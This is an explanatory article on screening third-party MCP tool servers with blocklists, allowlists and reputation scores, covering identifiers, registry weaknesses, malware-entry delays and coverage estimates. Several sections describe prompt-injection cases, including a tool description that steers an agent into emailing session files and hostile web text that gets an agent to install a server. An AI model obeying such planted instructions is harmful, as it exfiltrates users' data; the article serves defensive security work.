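# Blocklists and reputation scores for filtering the third-party tool servers that AI agents use

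## Third-party tool servers and the decision to admit one

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it take actions, such as opening files, sending mail, querying a database or running code. It takes many of these actions through tool servers, programs that offer it functions to call. Third parties write many of these servers and sometimes run them too, so someone has to decide whether an agent may connect to a given one. Blocklists and reputation scores can inform that decision. A blocklist names servers, packages or publishers that someone has already judged harmful. A reputation score is a grade or number, updated over time, that summarises evidence about a server's conduct, quality or publisher. Spam filters and web browsers have long used both.

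The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for exchanging messages between agents and tool servers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced it in November 2024. When the maintainers announced the July 2026 version, they counted close to half a billion downloads a month of the main software kits for building MCP programs (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Automated builds download the same kit repeatedly, so this figure is a poor measure of how many people use the kits, but its size does mean that connecting agents to outside tools has become ordinary software work.

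### One request, out and back

Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) divides the work among a host, clients and servers. The host is the application that runs the agent and connects it to tool servers, such as the code editor Cursor or Claude Desktop. Within the host, a separate client connects to each server, which offers the tools.

Suppose a user asks a desktop assistant which customers have unpaid invoices, and the host is already connected to a database server. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (Li and Gao, 2025) describes how the system handles such a request. The host has already fetched the server's list of tools, each with a name, parameters and a prose description. It sends the model this list, the host's own standing instructions and the conversation so far, including the user's question. The model returns the name of a tool and values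 for its parameters. The host forwards these through the client as a short structured message. The server runs the query and returns the rows to the host, which passes them to the model. The model then calls another tool or writes the answer.

The server receives a query and not the chat, under a design principle in the MCP specification that servers should not read the whole conversation or see into other servers. This principle limits what reaches a server, but not what the server's own text can do once the host has placed it in front of the model, next to the descriptions from every other connected server. *EXPLOITATION OF MODEL CONTEXT PROTOCOL IN AGENTIC AI DEPLOYMENTS* (2026), by the security company CYFIRMA, gives an example in which the description of a trivial tool tells the agent to call a different server's email function and attach whatever files the session has retrieved. The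 agent sends the email with the user's permissions, and the malicious server never contacts the mail server.

By default, the hosts that Li and Gao surveyed ask the user to confirm each tool call, though they also offer an auto-run mode that skips this step. There are few other safeguards. Li and Gao installed four hosts, wrote their own test servers, and compared what the model returned with what the host then did. The hosts did not independently verify the model's choice, and they even invoked tools that no longer existed and appeared only in the chat history. Li and Gao conclude that servers must be screened before they are connected, because a server's descriptions start to influence the model as soon as the host loads them, even if no one ever calls the tool.

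### Local programs and remote services

Google Cloud's *MCP server overview* distinguishes between local and remote servers. Local servers typically run on the user's machine and communicate with the host through standard input and output. Remote servers run on the provider's infrastructure and have a web address. The host's configuration file lists a local server as a command with its arguments and a remote server as a URL.

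A local server runs with the same privileges as the host application, so unless the host confines it, it can read the user's files, use the network and start other programs without the agent calling anything. The command that starts the server can also do harm. One example in Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* is a single line that installs a package and then sends the user's private login key to an outside address. *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains*, by the software security company OX Security, shows that the official kits run whatever command the configuration contains and return an error only afterwards if no server appeared. OX calls this a vulnerability, but reports that Anthropic calls it expected behaviour and leaves it to developers to check what goes into the command. On either view, a check that runs after the start command is too late for the decision to admit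 a server.

A remote server does not run on the user's machine, but it receives the arguments that the agent sends, which may include private data, and any access token that the user has granted it. It can return false results or text that steers the model. CYFIRMA notes that a remote server cannot directly execute commands on the user's machine, but an agent that has a tool for running commands can execute them there on the server's behalf. Remote servers are also harder to examine because their code stays with the operator, whereas a local server usually comes as a package that a reviewer can open.

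### How a server reaches an agent

The simplest way to admit a tool server is for the user to find it in a registry, a catalogue of tool servers, and copy a few lines into the host's configuration or click an install button. If the user clicks a button, *MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server Installation* (Delimarsky, 2025) requires the client to show the exact command in full, warn that it may be dangerous and wait for explicit approval. Delimarsky concedes that people approve malicious commands despite warnings, and that a skilled attacker can make a command look legitimate.

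A project file can also declare a server. Software teams keep these files with their code so that everyone gets the same tools. A developer who opens someone else's project may therefore encounter a server she didn't seek out.

An agent that can search the web and edit files can also find a server itself and add it to its own configuration, and an attacker can lead it to a fake repository while it searches. OX demonstrated a variant against Windsurf, an AI code editor, in which hostile text from a website got the agent to write a new server into the configuration file. The editor then started that server with no further action by the user.

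Only people who click the install button see a warning placed on it. The host has to start the server's command or open the connection however the server was added, and the MCP specification already gives the host control over connection permissions. The host, or a proxy that carries all its connections, is therefore the natural place for a check.

### What a registry listing is worth

Many users rely on the registry to vet servers. OX Security tested this vetting by submitting a harmless proof of concept for a malicious server to eleven MCP marketplaces. Nine accepted it, according to OX's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers*. OX's summary for managers, *The MCP Supply Chain Risk*, adds that the nine did so without review and that only GitHub's managed registry blocked the submission. The summary does not account for the eleventh marketplace. CYFIRMA repeats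 OX's count without independently confirming it.

The test was small, and OX sells products that address the problem it reports. The test measured only whether marketplaces accept a malicious submission, not how many malicious servers they hold or how quickly they remove one after a complaint. But if nine of eleven marketplaces will list a malicious server without reviewing it, a listing is almost no evidence that a server is safe.

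OX advises installing only from verified sources such as GitHub's registry. That is sensible, but "verified" can mean several things. The MCP Registry, a separate catalogue, checks whether a publisher controls the package being listed, which doesn't stop publishers from listing malicious packages of their own. OSV's *CVE-2026-45781*, an entry in a public database of software flaws, records that before version 1.7.9 the registry skipped this check for container images (programs packaged with everything they need to run) whenever the site storing the image was refusing requests because they were too frequent. A logged-in publisher could then list someone else's image under their own name.

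Many registries hold no software. Li and Gao found that mcp.so, Pulse MCP and two others are indexes of links to code hosted elsewhere, usually on GitHub. The program behind a link could therefore change the day after someone carefully reviewed the listing.

### Four kinds of bad server

"Bad" covers servers that have little in common, and a filter that catches one sort may be useless against another.

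Some servers are malicious from the start. Their makers may give them names close to that of a trusted server (Li and Gao's example is github-mcp in place of github) or hide instructions in a tool description. Blocklists are best suited to these servers, because they were never benign and a decision to block one is unlikely to need revising.

Other servers turn malicious later, after a takeover or a change in the developer's intentions. *TrustShiftProbe* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) cites postmark-mcp, an email package that was harmless for fifteen versions before an update began leaking the messages it handled. Any reputation score computed before that update would have been good, and accurate at the time.

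A much larger group of servers seems to be honest but vulnerable or abandoned. Li and Gao scanned servers from the four link-only registries and found 833 with exploitable flaws and 18 with suspicious or vulnerable tool descriptions. These figures only roughly separate mistakes from malice, because the second would miss malicious code with a clean description. Popular servers can be vulnerable too, and OX Security's *MCP Security Alert* reports flaws in two widely used open-source ones. An abandoned server's listing can become malicious without further action by its developer. If a developer deletes or renames an account and a registry still links to the old name, an attacker can register that name and take over the listing.

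Servers in the last group are merely unreliable. They time out, return the wrong rows or delete things by mistake. MCP's security guidance lists bugs in legitimate servers among the causes of irrecoverable data loss, so unreliability can do as much damage as an attack. It can also look like an attack. Rostamzadeh and colleagues point out that the host observes only a server's reply, not its inner workings, and in one of the attacks they built, the server returns an empty list of results. A harmless server with a broken database connection may do the same. It might take a long record of replies to tell the two apart, since a single reply is not enough.

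### Two questions and four terms

A blocklist shows whether anyone has caught a server doing harm, while a reputation score rates the server's record. Being on a careful blocklist is strong evidence that a server is harmful, but not being on one is only weak evidence that it is safe, because a harmful server may not have been caught. Reputation scores allow for degrees, so they can also cover vulnerable and unreliable servers, which blocklists mostly leave out. However, a score needs evidence, and a server published yesterday has none. A server that is on no blocklist and has no score based on evidence is an unknown server.

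Four more terms belong to the decision itself.

- The gate is the check that decides whether an agent may connect to a server, and on what terms. Example: a company's host looks up every new server before it runs the start command, and runs the doubtful ones without network access.
- An allowlist is a list of servers that someone has approved in advance, with everything else refused. Example: a bank permits the twelve servers that its security staff have read through, and an employee who wants a thirteenth has to apply.
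- The base rate is the share of harmful servers among those that reach the gate, before any check. Example: if 1,000 servers reach the gate in a year and 5 of them are harmful, the base rate is 0.5%.
- A false block is the refusal of a harmless server. Example: the gate turns away a genuine weather service because its name resembles one on the blocklist.

The base rate is the hardest of these to estimate. Li and Gao collected 67,057 servers from six registries and found 18 suspicious descriptions, but dividing one number by the other does not give the base rate, because the 18 came from only part of the collection and the scanner looked for particular signs of trouble. Even a better scan of the registries would not give the rate among servers considered for admission. Those servers are not a random sample, because users favour well-known ones and attackers work to get theirs chosen.

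## Identifying the server before looking it up

A gate needs a way to identify a server before it can look it up. Suppose a security team learns that a server called quick-notes steals files and puts that name on its blocklist. If quick-notes is only the name one user typed into her configuration file, the entry will miss the server wherever a colleague gave it a different name, and it will block any harmless server with the same name. Scores have the same weakness, because a good score for a web address describes whoever ran the server there when the evidence was collected, and someone else may run it now.

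List entries and scores refer to tool servers by six main identifiers. One is the file hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents.

| Identifier | What it pins down | How cheaply it changes | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | One entry in one user's configuration | Free: the user retypes a word | Everything about the program or service behind it |
| Address | The host, and sometimes the path, of a remote server | A new subdomain is often free; a new domain costs a few dollars a year | New code or a new owner at the same address |
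| Start command | The launcher, the package or file, and the arguments of a local server | Free: one extra flag makes a different command | New contents behind the same command |
| Package and version | One release in one package registry | Free: the developer publishes again under a new number or name | The same code under another name; dependencies that change under a pinned version |
| File hash | The exact bytes of one file | Free: one altered byte gives a new hash | Every variant, and whatever the program downloads once it runs |
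| Publisher | The account or domain behind a release | A new account is free but has no record | A takeover of the publisher's account |

Identifiers that are easy to change mostly hurt blocklists, because an attacker whose server is on one wants a new identifier. With allowlists and good reputation scores, an attacker instead tries to take over or copy an identifier that others already trust. A file hash is therefore poor for blocking, since anyone can change it by altering the file, but excellent for approving, since nobody can practically build a malicious file with the same hash as an approved one. A label is poor for both purposes because it is easy to change and easy to copy.

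### Claude Code's matching rules

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lets an administrator set lists of allowed and denied servers. According to Anthropic's *Control MCP server access for your organization*, each entry identifies servers by name, URL or start command.

Users choose the name themselves, and Anthropic warns that a name entry "is not a security control", since a user can call any server `github`. Claude Code partly compensates for this. Once an allowlist contains a URL entry, every remote server that users add must match a listed URL, even if its name is approved. Command entries do the same for local servers. But if an administrator lists names and commands but no URLs, any remote server that a user gives an approved name will pass.

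GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, accepts the same three kinds of entry, and GitHub's *MCP allowlists in enterprise managed settings* (2026) calls the name a convenience. GitHub can also check servers against a company's private registry, but this check compares only names or IDs. GitHub's *MCP private registry enforcement* says a user can bypass it by editing a configuration file.

Claude Code matches commands exactly, including every argument and its order, so an entry for `npx -y server` matches neither `npx server` nor `npx -y server --flag`. (npx is a launcher that downloads a package from the npm registry and runs it.) Exact matching is safe in an allowlist, though sometimes annoying, because Claude Code refuses any variant, but it weakens a blocklist because variants of a blocked command don't match the entry. For example, Anthropic's sample configuration denies `npx -y unapproved-package`,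 and a user could get around that entry by adding a harmless flag or using another launcher. The sample also has a strict allowlist, which would still stop the variant. An organisation that deploys only a blocklist, which Anthropic also offers as a pattern, doesn't have that protection.

Even an exact match doesn't determine what code will run. The sample allowlist approves a file-access server through an npx command that gives no version number, so the entry covers whichever release npx runs. Li and Gao note that npx fetches the newest release every time if the command includes the `latest` tag. Another entry approves a Python script by its file path, so it would still match if someone rewrote the script.

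URL entries may contain wildcards. The pattern `*.example.com/*` covers every subdomain of example.com, and a pattern with no path covers every path on the host. Claude Code ignores capitalization and a trailing dot in hostnames, so writing `Mcp.Example.com` doesn't get around an entry for `mcp.example.com`. GitHub likewise converts URLs to a standard form before comparing them.

Entries can also contain variables, which Claude Code fills in before matching. If filling one in would change the host in a URL entry, Claude Code ignores the entry in an allowlist but still applies it in a denylist, so both rules favor blocking the server. Even so, Anthropic advises using literal URLs and commands for any entry that must be reliably enforced.

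### Narrow entries and broad ones

A narrow blocklist entry, such as a hash or an exact command, rarely blocks a harmless server but misses close variants of the harmful one. Amp, another coding agent, matches more broadly. Amp's *MCP Registry Allowlist* explains that it matches the package name and the type of package registry, regardless of which supported launcher starts the package or which version the command requests. A blocklist that worked this way would catch the reworded npx command.

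A rule this broad has drawbacks. Amp has to refuse launcher options and environment variables that could swap in different code, including alternate package registries, direct URLs and changes to `PATH`, the setting that determines where a computer looks for programs. Approving a package name also approves its future releases, so postmark-mcp, an email package, would have stayed approved when it turned malicious after fifteen harmless versions.

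Packages can also have nearly identical names. Li and Gao found 408 groups of npm packages that shared a base name and differed only in an affix, such as `-mcp` or `-mcp-server`. In 80.6% of the groups, the packages came from different developers. That doesn't make any of them malicious, but it makes blocking by name awkward. An entry for one exact name won't block the similar names, while a pattern that covers every affix will probably block the genuine product as well.

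Remote servers can share a hostname, so a blocklist entry that covers the whole hostname can also block servers that have nothing to do with the offender. *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026), an article contributed to The Hacker News by an OX Security researcher, reports that the company surveyed 15,465 publicly listed servers and found only 5,095 distinct hostnames. That is about three listings per hostname, though some listings are probably the same server in several registries.

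The survey also found that 0.45% of the hostnames, or about 23, belonged to consumer tunnelling services, mostly ngrok. These services give a program on someone's own computer a public web address. A blocklist entry for one tunnel address may be useless as soon as the operator opens another, but blocking the service's whole domain also blocks all its other customers.

How broad a block should be depends on what the investigators found. If a malicious operator controls an entire domain, the investigators can block the domain. If the server is on a shared host, they should block its full address, and if only one release of a legitimate package is harmful, they should block that release.

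### Why remote servers are harder to pin down

A reviewer can hash a local package but not a remote server, because the server's code stays on the operator's machines. OX points out that this code can differ entirely from the server's public repository, so even a careful review of the repository may cover code the service doesn't run. OX gives no figure for how often this happens, and an outsider would struggle to produce one.

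A server's address may change. In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) examined the official MCP Registry as of August 2026, when it listed 21,643 servers. Of the 8,900 that had published more than one version, 370 (4.2%) had moved their remote address to a different host while keeping their registry name. Kraishan thinks most of these moves were routine, but neither the registry nor the host application can distinguish a migration from a takeover. A block on the old address would miss a server that moved, and a score attached to the registry name would carry over to the new host even if someone else runs it.

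The Model Context Protocol registry ties each server name to a verified GitHub account or web domain, so only someone who controls the GitHub account alice can publish `io.github.alice/weather-server`. According to the software vendor StackOne, a remote server's address must also be on the verified domain. But the registry has no field for tool definitions, the descriptions and parameters that a server presents to the model, so a publisher can rewrite every tool without changing anything the registry stores. Kraishan found no tool definitions in any of the registry's 72,606 version records.

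Another approach is to identify a server by its behaviour. *ProbeID* (2026) describes software that sends a server test requests and compares the answers with stored fingerprints. The researchers tried it on three official MCP servers and an impostor of each. Two of the impostors ran the official program but served altered files or records. Their executables, tool definitions and descriptions were identical to the originals', so a hash of the program would have matched, but the method still distinguished the impostors from the official servers.

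That result is encouraging, but the test was fairly easy. Each of those two impostors had altered half of its files or records, which makes a tampered answer easy to find. The method's formal guarantee also holds only if it samples enough answers and the fingerprints are far enough apart. A server whose honest answers change daily, such as one that reads mail, would also be hard to fingerprint this way.

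### How a new owner inherits an old record

Suppose a company's agents call a server at tools.example.com. The company has that hostname on its allowlist, and a scoring service rates it highly after two years without incident. The server's developer then loses interest and lets the domain lapse. A stranger registers it, points it at her own machine and obtains a new security certificate, which proves only that she now controls the domain. The agents' next requests go to her machine. The hostname still matches the allowlist entry and still has a high score, and it isn't on any blocklist because nobody has yet caught her doing anything malicious.

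OX's survey found that 2.3% of the hostnames, about 117, no longer resolved to an address. Six of these were on expired domains that anyone could register for $4 to $12 a year. Whoever registered one would take over the server's identity and receive requests from any agent still set up to call it.

Six hostnames out of 5,095 is a small number, and the article doesn't report whether any agent still calls them. The sample is also a little uncertain, because the article counts five registries, while Infosecurity Magazine's *MCP Is Creating Major Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn*, covering the same research, names three. Still, the attack is cheap, and it has worked elsewhere. *What Gets Measured Gets Managed* (2025) recounts a campaign in which criminals re-registered the domain of a web analytics service that had closed in 2014. A 2022 report found that they were using the domain to serve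 code that steals card details, and that the campaign affected more than 40 online shops.

Account names can also change hands. GitHub releases the name of a deleted account after 90 days. Among 1,379 dead server links in mid-2025, Li and Gao found 212 whose account names anyone could claim. They also found 304 renamed accounts behind links that still worked, and the old names of those accounts were available too. A score or allowlist entry tied to one of these names would pass to whoever claimed the name.

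A domain can also keep a bad reputation after it changes hands. *DomainDynamics* (2024) describes a domain that attackers once used. It had since changed owners and gone offline, but some of the security engines whose verdicts VirusTotal collects still labelled it malicious. This is a single hand-picked case, so it doesn't show how often outdated records cause false blocks.

A record should therefore count only for the owner it was about. *Zombies in Alternate Realities* (2026) uses the term "ownership epoch" for a period in which one user continuously controls a domain name. The paper studies systems that link domain names to other names, and finds that how long a stale link lasts depends on its expiry date and how quickly someone revokes it. The same is true of blocklist entries and reputation scores. A domain's registration date helps, since evidence older than the current registration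 is about a different owner. But it won't reveal every change of owner, because a domain can be sold without its registration lapsing.

### What to record

For a local package, the gate should do the following before it runs the start command:

1. Save the whole command, with its arguments and any environment variables that could change what runs.
2. Record the package registry, the exact package name and the version. If the command gives no version, choose one and write it in. Some commands run code straight from a GitHub link, as 73% of the 127 installation guides surveyed by Maloyan and Namiot (2026), in *Breaking the Protocol*, told readers to do. In that case, record the repository and the exact revision.
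3. Download the package without running it, and hash the file.
4. Record the publisher's verified name. For npm packages, the MCP Registry requires a matching name inside the package, so the gate can confirm that the two belong together.

A remote server needs a different set:

1. Save the full address in a standard form, with the hostname as a separate entry.
2. Look up when the current registration of the domain began.
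3. Record the publisher's registry name, and whether the address sits on a domain that the publisher controls.
4. Fetch the tool definitions, keep a copy and hash it. The gate should do this itself, before the host shows any of the text to the model.
5. If some answers ought to stay constant, save a few test requests with their replies.

Each record also needs a date, a reason and an expiry. Cisco's *Allow an internal MCP server* shows a trust entry with a hash, a note of who reviewed the server and an end date six months after the review. Cisco advises against pinning by name, because that trusts anyone who can write the file. The name can stay in the record so people can recognise the server, but the gate should use the other identifiers for lookups.

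## Checking a blocklist of known-bad servers

A match on a blocklist means only that someone examined the program or service behind the listed identifier and judged it harmful. It doesn't show that the publisher's other work is harmful.

OSV's *MAL-2026-5479* (2026), a typical entry, covers mcp-server-github, an npm package whose name resembles that of Model Context Protocol's official GitHub server. When someone installs the package, a script sends the computer's name, the current folder and a few details of its software to an address that the package's author controls. The entry lists the affected versions, that address, and hashes of a package file and the script, so a gate could match on any of them.

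The word "malicious" covers a wide range of harm. Amazon, which reported this package, describes a script that identifies the machine but doesn't steal passwords. The outside address contains the word "canary", so the author may only have been counting how many people install the wrong package. In an advisory included in the same entry, GitHub tells anyone who installed it to treat the computer as fully compromised. A gate should refuse the package in either case, but a security team deciding whether to wipe forty laptops should also read the evidence behind the label.

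### From the first attack to a blocked connection

After an attack begins, someone has to discover it, verify it and publish an entry. The gate then has to download and apply the entry, and each of these steps adds a delay.

The time to discovery varies the most. On 21 October 2026, attackers released a malicious version of LiteLLM, a popular Python package for connecting programs to language models. It stayed on PyPI, the main Python registry, for 104 minutes, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026). *CHASE* (2026), a paper on analysing Python packages, cites a package that stole Amazon cloud credentials and went undiscovered on PyPI from March 2021 to November 2024, by which time it had 37,100 downloads. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, describes how a group linked to North Korea put a malicious file into the npm package typo-crypto in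 March 2025. The package's OSV number, MAL-2026-3400, dates from 2026, so the entry came at least nine months later.

Douglas (2026) says in *Detecting Malicious Packages using the OSV API* that OSV classifies most malicious open-source packages within three days. He gives no data, though the claim is plausible for attacks on popular packages, which many people watch. Any such figure leaves out packages nobody has found yet, so the typical delay looks shorter than it is.

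Scanners raise false alarms, so people have to spend time verifying what they flag. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) reports a 37-day trial on 91,949 PyPI packages, in which a detector found an average of 2.48 malicious packages a day and raised 2 false alarms a day. Its makers had tuned it to flag only about one harmless package in a thousand, but harmless packages are so much more common than malicious ones that nearly half the entries on a blocklist of everything it flagged would have been harmless.

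Reports of malicious packages can take minutes or days to be published. OSV's malicious-package records come from a repository run by the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, which imports reports from Amazon, GitHub and others. It imported Amazon's report on the package mcp-server-github after 12 minutes, but took six and a half days to import Amazon's report on another package, open-agents-ai. GitHub's advisory on mcp-server-github arrived 72 days after Amazon's first report and widened the entry from two named versions to all versions.

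The download delay depends on how the gate looks up servers. OSV accepts a query with a package name, a registry and a version, and returns any matching records. A gate that sends this query for every new server gets an entry as soon as OSV publishes it, but it needs a working connection to OSV. A gate that copies the list every night can be almost a day behind, and the LiteLLM release was published and removed in less time than that.

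Finally, the host has to apply the entry. Claude Code's denylist covers nearly every server, whatever its source, but Anthropic leaves administrators and users to fill it, so someone has to turn an OSV record into a command or URL entry. A running session may also keep a server for a while. When an administrator withdraws a centrally provided server, an interactive session disconnects from it after reading the new settings, but a non-interactive run keeps it until the run ends.

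### MIOU, February to November 2026

An operation that the security company Apiiro calls MIOU used GitHub repositories to spread malware. *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes two of these repositories, which posed as MCP servers for customers of the crypto exchanges Lighter and Aster. The attack required a user to clone one and add it to an agent. In Apiiro's test on Windows, the server began fetching its hidden payload about 18 seconds after it started, before the agent had called any tool. The payload included a program that replaced any crypto address the user copied with one of the attackers' own.

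The attackers' addresses received their first payments in February. Oliver Zehentleitner published an account of an earlier wave in April, and Apiiro published its report on 26 November. By then GitHub had removed 17 repositories, according to ThreatRoundup's *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Rob You* (2026), but the operation was still adding new ones two days later. When Apiiro's report came out, the operation had been running for about nine months, about seven of them after the first public account.

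Those nine months cover the whole operation. MIOU also offered fake trading bots and wallet tools, so the first payments may have come through those rather than the MCP servers. The Hacker News points out that the $49,900 that reached the addresses doesn't measure victims' losses.

Lists were slow to help partly because MIOU published nothing through npm or PyPI, so a gate that looked up package names would have found no entry. Public threat feeds did cover the operation, but they identified its malware as StealC, a known commercial program. Apiiro disagrees because the malware's encryption and configuration format differ from StealC's. A mislabeled entry can still be used for blocking, but it can mislead the people who clean up afterwards.

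Blocking the domains that supplied the payload would have helped more, since many repositories shared them. But it would not have been enough, because in 29 of the 36 repositories that were live when Apiiro reported, the code could fall back to IP addresses if the domains failed.

Publicity doesn't necessarily end a malware campaign. In February 2026, The Hacker News (2026) reported that researchers at Straiker had found a malicious copy of an MCP server for Oura health data. The copy delivered malware called SmartLoader. FakeGit, a large campaign that spread SmartLoader through GitHub, peaked two months later, in April.

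### Public lists and what they hold

AgentGate, an open-source tool for checking MCP servers, has an advisory database for this purpose. By the project's count, the database had 110 entries in August 2026, including at least 30 malicious npm packages. Its maintainers say they unpack each of these packages before listing it. One of them, anthropic-setup, sends all of Claude Code's traffic through an attacker's proxy, and it was still on npm when they checked. The project's GitHub page shows no stars, so probably few outsiders have tested these claims.

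AgentGate's database is small compared with the number of malicious repositories. Help Net Security's *AI agents tricked into recommending malicious GitHub repositories* (2026) reports that the security company Island found more than 800 repositories from the FakeGit campaign posing as MCP servers or as skills, which are add-ons for agents. Public AI registries had more than 600 listings for the campaign's repositories. Even if every AgentGate entry named a different one of the 800, the database would cover less than a seventh of them. Island published a list of repositories and file hashes that a gate could also load.

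OSV is far larger. *A Time Series Analysis of Malware Uploads to Programming Language Ecosystems* (2025) counted 20,481 malware entries for npm and 8,966 for PyPI. AWS's *Amazon Inspector Security Research* lists Amazon's own total as 188,550 malicious packages by 13 May 2026.

These totals are a poor guide to coverage. More than 150,000 of Amazon's reports concern one campaign that flooded npm with useless packages to earn crypto tokens, and AWS acknowledges that those packages might not steal credentials. Only 12 of the 188,550 reports were for PyPI packages, and Amazon had identified all 12 within the previous few days. Until that week, Amazon's list had almost no entries that would help a gate that mostly admits Python servers.

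OSV's malware records are also about packages, so a gate needs domain blocklists or similar lists for remote servers, and other lists for code that users clone straight from GitHub.

### Malicious packages and vulnerable versions

OSV and AgentGate both list legitimate software with security flaws alongside malware. In OSV, IDs for malicious packages begin with MAL, while those for flaws often begin with CVE. AgentGate's database includes postmark-mcp, the email package that turned malicious, and mcp-remote, a legitimate program that had a flaw attackers could use to run commands. Malware and security flaws are both good reasons to stop a connection, but they call for different actions.

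| What the entry covers | Example | At the gate | Where it has already run |
|---|---|---|---|
| A package that is malicious throughout | mcp-server-github | Refuse every version | Remove it and replace all secrets, using a different computer |
| One malicious release of an honest package | LiteLLM 1.107.0 | Refuse that release and allow one that investigators have cleared | Replace all secrets, because updating is not enough |
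| A version with a security flaw | mcp-remote before its repair | Require the repaired version | Update, then check whether anyone used the flaw |

A gate that doesn't distinguish malicious servers from carelessly written ones will block many legitimate servers. VirusTotal's *What 17,845 GitHub Repos Taught Us About Malicious MCP Servers* (2025) reports that an automated audit flagged nearly 8% of MCP repositories, or roughly 1,400, as potentially malicious. It also notes that careless programming can produce critical flaws without malicious intent.

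Flaws also take much longer to reach a list. *Original Sin of npm* (2026) measured the time from an npm package's first vulnerable release until the flaw was published in OSV or the US government's vulnerability database. The median was about 71 months. This isn't comparable with the delay for malware, which does harm from the start, because perhaps nobody, even attackers, knew of the flaw for most of that time.

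### Wrongful entries

On 26 May 2026, OSV withdrew 157 malware entries. According to daily.dev's summary, the entries came from Amazon's automated detection and listed FastAPI, a widely used Python framework, and many MCP servers. Security scanners and companies' build systems had already picked up the entries, and maintainers had to prove that their packages were clean.

daily.dev also reports that Amazon's feed had been going into the database without human validation since October 2025. That is hard to square with the published procedures. AWS describes a combination of automated detection and expert review, and OpenSSF's *How to contribute* requires a review of every submission. Whatever review took place, it let through an entry for FastAPI.

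OSV's *MAL-2026-4628* (2026), the entry for open-agents-ai, gives weak evidence that the package is malicious. Amazon reported that the package runs scripts during installation, reads the user's name and contacts the network. Amazon argued that this combination has the "structural shape" of data theft, but didn't identify any stolen data or an address that received it. OSV withdrew the entry 13 hours after the OpenSSF repository imported it. In contrast, the entry for mcp-server-github identifies both the data and the address. A reviewer who has time to read only part of an entry should look for those two details.

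To appeal, a maintainer opens an issue in the OpenSSF repository and gives the package, the versions in dispute and any relevant links. If the whole report is wrong, OpenSSF moves it to a folder of withdrawn reports and adds the time of withdrawal. If only some versions are harmless, it marks those versions as false positives. The instructions give no deadline for an answer, so a company that needs the server before OpenSSF responds has to make its own exception.

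Withdrawals can be mistaken too. OpenSourceMalware, a site that tracks malicious packages, reports that some of the 157 packages were malware and that Amazon started adding them back. *Google's OSV Fix Just Added 500+ New Advisories* (Leitschuh, 2025) also describes a bug that removed flaws marked as disputed from OSV's feeds. More than 500 advisories came back when OSV fixed it.

A gate should therefore refresh old entries as well as fetch new ones. OSV still returns the open-agents-ai record when queried by ID, with a withdrawal time added. A gate that checks only whether the record exists would keep blocking the package.

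### What absence from the list tells you

Suppose 1,000 servers reach a gate and 20 of them are harmful, a base rate of 2%. The blocklist covers 30% of harmful servers and lists no harmless ones. The gate refuses 6 servers, which leaves 994, and 14 of those are harmful. The risk that an unlisted server is harmful is 14/994, or 1.41%.

In general, let p be the base rate and c the coverage. Harmful servers that the list misses make up a share p(1 − c) of all arrivals. The list removes a share pc, so 1 − pc remain, and

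remaining risk = p(1 − c) / (1 − pc).

The table shows the result for several levels of coverage at a base rate of 2%.

| Coverage | Risk that an unlisted server is harmful |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.00% |
| 30% | 1.41% |
| 60% | 0.81% |
| 90% | 0.20% |
| 99% | 0.02% |

When harmful servers are rare, the remaining risk is close to p(1 − c), so a list with 30% coverage removes slightly less than 30% of the risk. Checking the list is worthwhile if lookups use few resources, but a server's absence from it doesn't justify giving that server access to the company's mail.

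Wrongful entries barely change the remaining risk. If the list also blocked 1% of the harmless servers in the example, it would be 1.42%. Those entries harm the people whose servers the gate wrongly refuses.

Coverage in the formula is the share of harmful servers reaching the gate that the blocklist catches. This can be much lower than its coverage of all harmful servers ever found, because by the time a package is listed, its registry has often deleted it, so it no longer reaches the gate. Poor matching, such as comparing whole start commands, lowers coverage further.

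### Estimating coverage from two lists

Nobody has a complete count of harmful servers, so a blocklist's coverage can only be estimated. One method measures the overlap between two independently compiled lists. Ecologists use the same method to estimate how many fish are in a lake, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next.

Suppose the first list has 60 harmful servers, the second has 50, and 15 are on both. The first list has 15 of the 50 servers on the second, or 30%. If those 50 are a fair sample of all harmful servers, the first list covers about 30% of the total. The total is then 60/0.30, or 200. The same calculation is often written as

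total = (size of first list × size of second list) / number shared = (60 × 50) / 15 = 200.

The second list covers 25% of the harmful servers. The two lists together contain 95 different servers, so a gate that used both would cover about 48% of the harmful servers and miss about 105.

With only 15 shared entries, the estimated total is sensitive to chance. Its approximate 95% range is 130 to 260, which puts the first list's coverage between 23% and 46%.

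Copying is a worse problem because it increases the overlap without any new discoveries. Suppose the second list's maintainers copy 20 more entries from the first. Their list now has 70 entries, 35 of them shared. The formula gives a total of 60 × 70 / 35, or 120, so the first list appears to cover 50% of harmful servers. It still covers 30%, because the actual total is still 200.

Copying is common among the public lists. Amazon and GitHub both send reports to the OpenSSF repository, OSV publishes the repository's records, and AgentGate regularly searches OSV and GitHub's advisories for new entries. Comparing AgentGate with OSV would therefore overstate the coverage of both. OSV's malware records give the source of each report, so someone making the estimate could compare only the servers that each team found for itself.

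Lists can overlap too much even if nobody copies. If two teams both search for misspelled names of popular packages, they'll find many of the same servers and miss the same subtle ones. Overlap can also be misleadingly low, because a team that studies npm packages and a team that studies remote servers may share no entries, however well or badly each covers its own field.

### Measured overlap and delay

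Before MCP existed, researchers studied these problems in threat-intelligence feeds, which are lists of internet addresses, domain names and file hashes that security companies and volunteers have linked to attacks. *Reading the Tea Leaves* (Li, Dunn and colleagues, 2019), an early comparison of such feeds, calls it entirely reasonable to expect that information about known threats will help people defend against future ones. How much a feed helps depends on how much of the threat it covers, and how soon.

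*A different cup of TI* (2020) compares the lists of two leading commercial vendors. For 22 groups of attackers that both vendors claimed to track, the lists overlapped by an average of only 2.5% to 4.0%. Entries found on both lists reached the second vendor about a month after the first, on average. The vendors' lists also had almost no overlap with four large open feeds.

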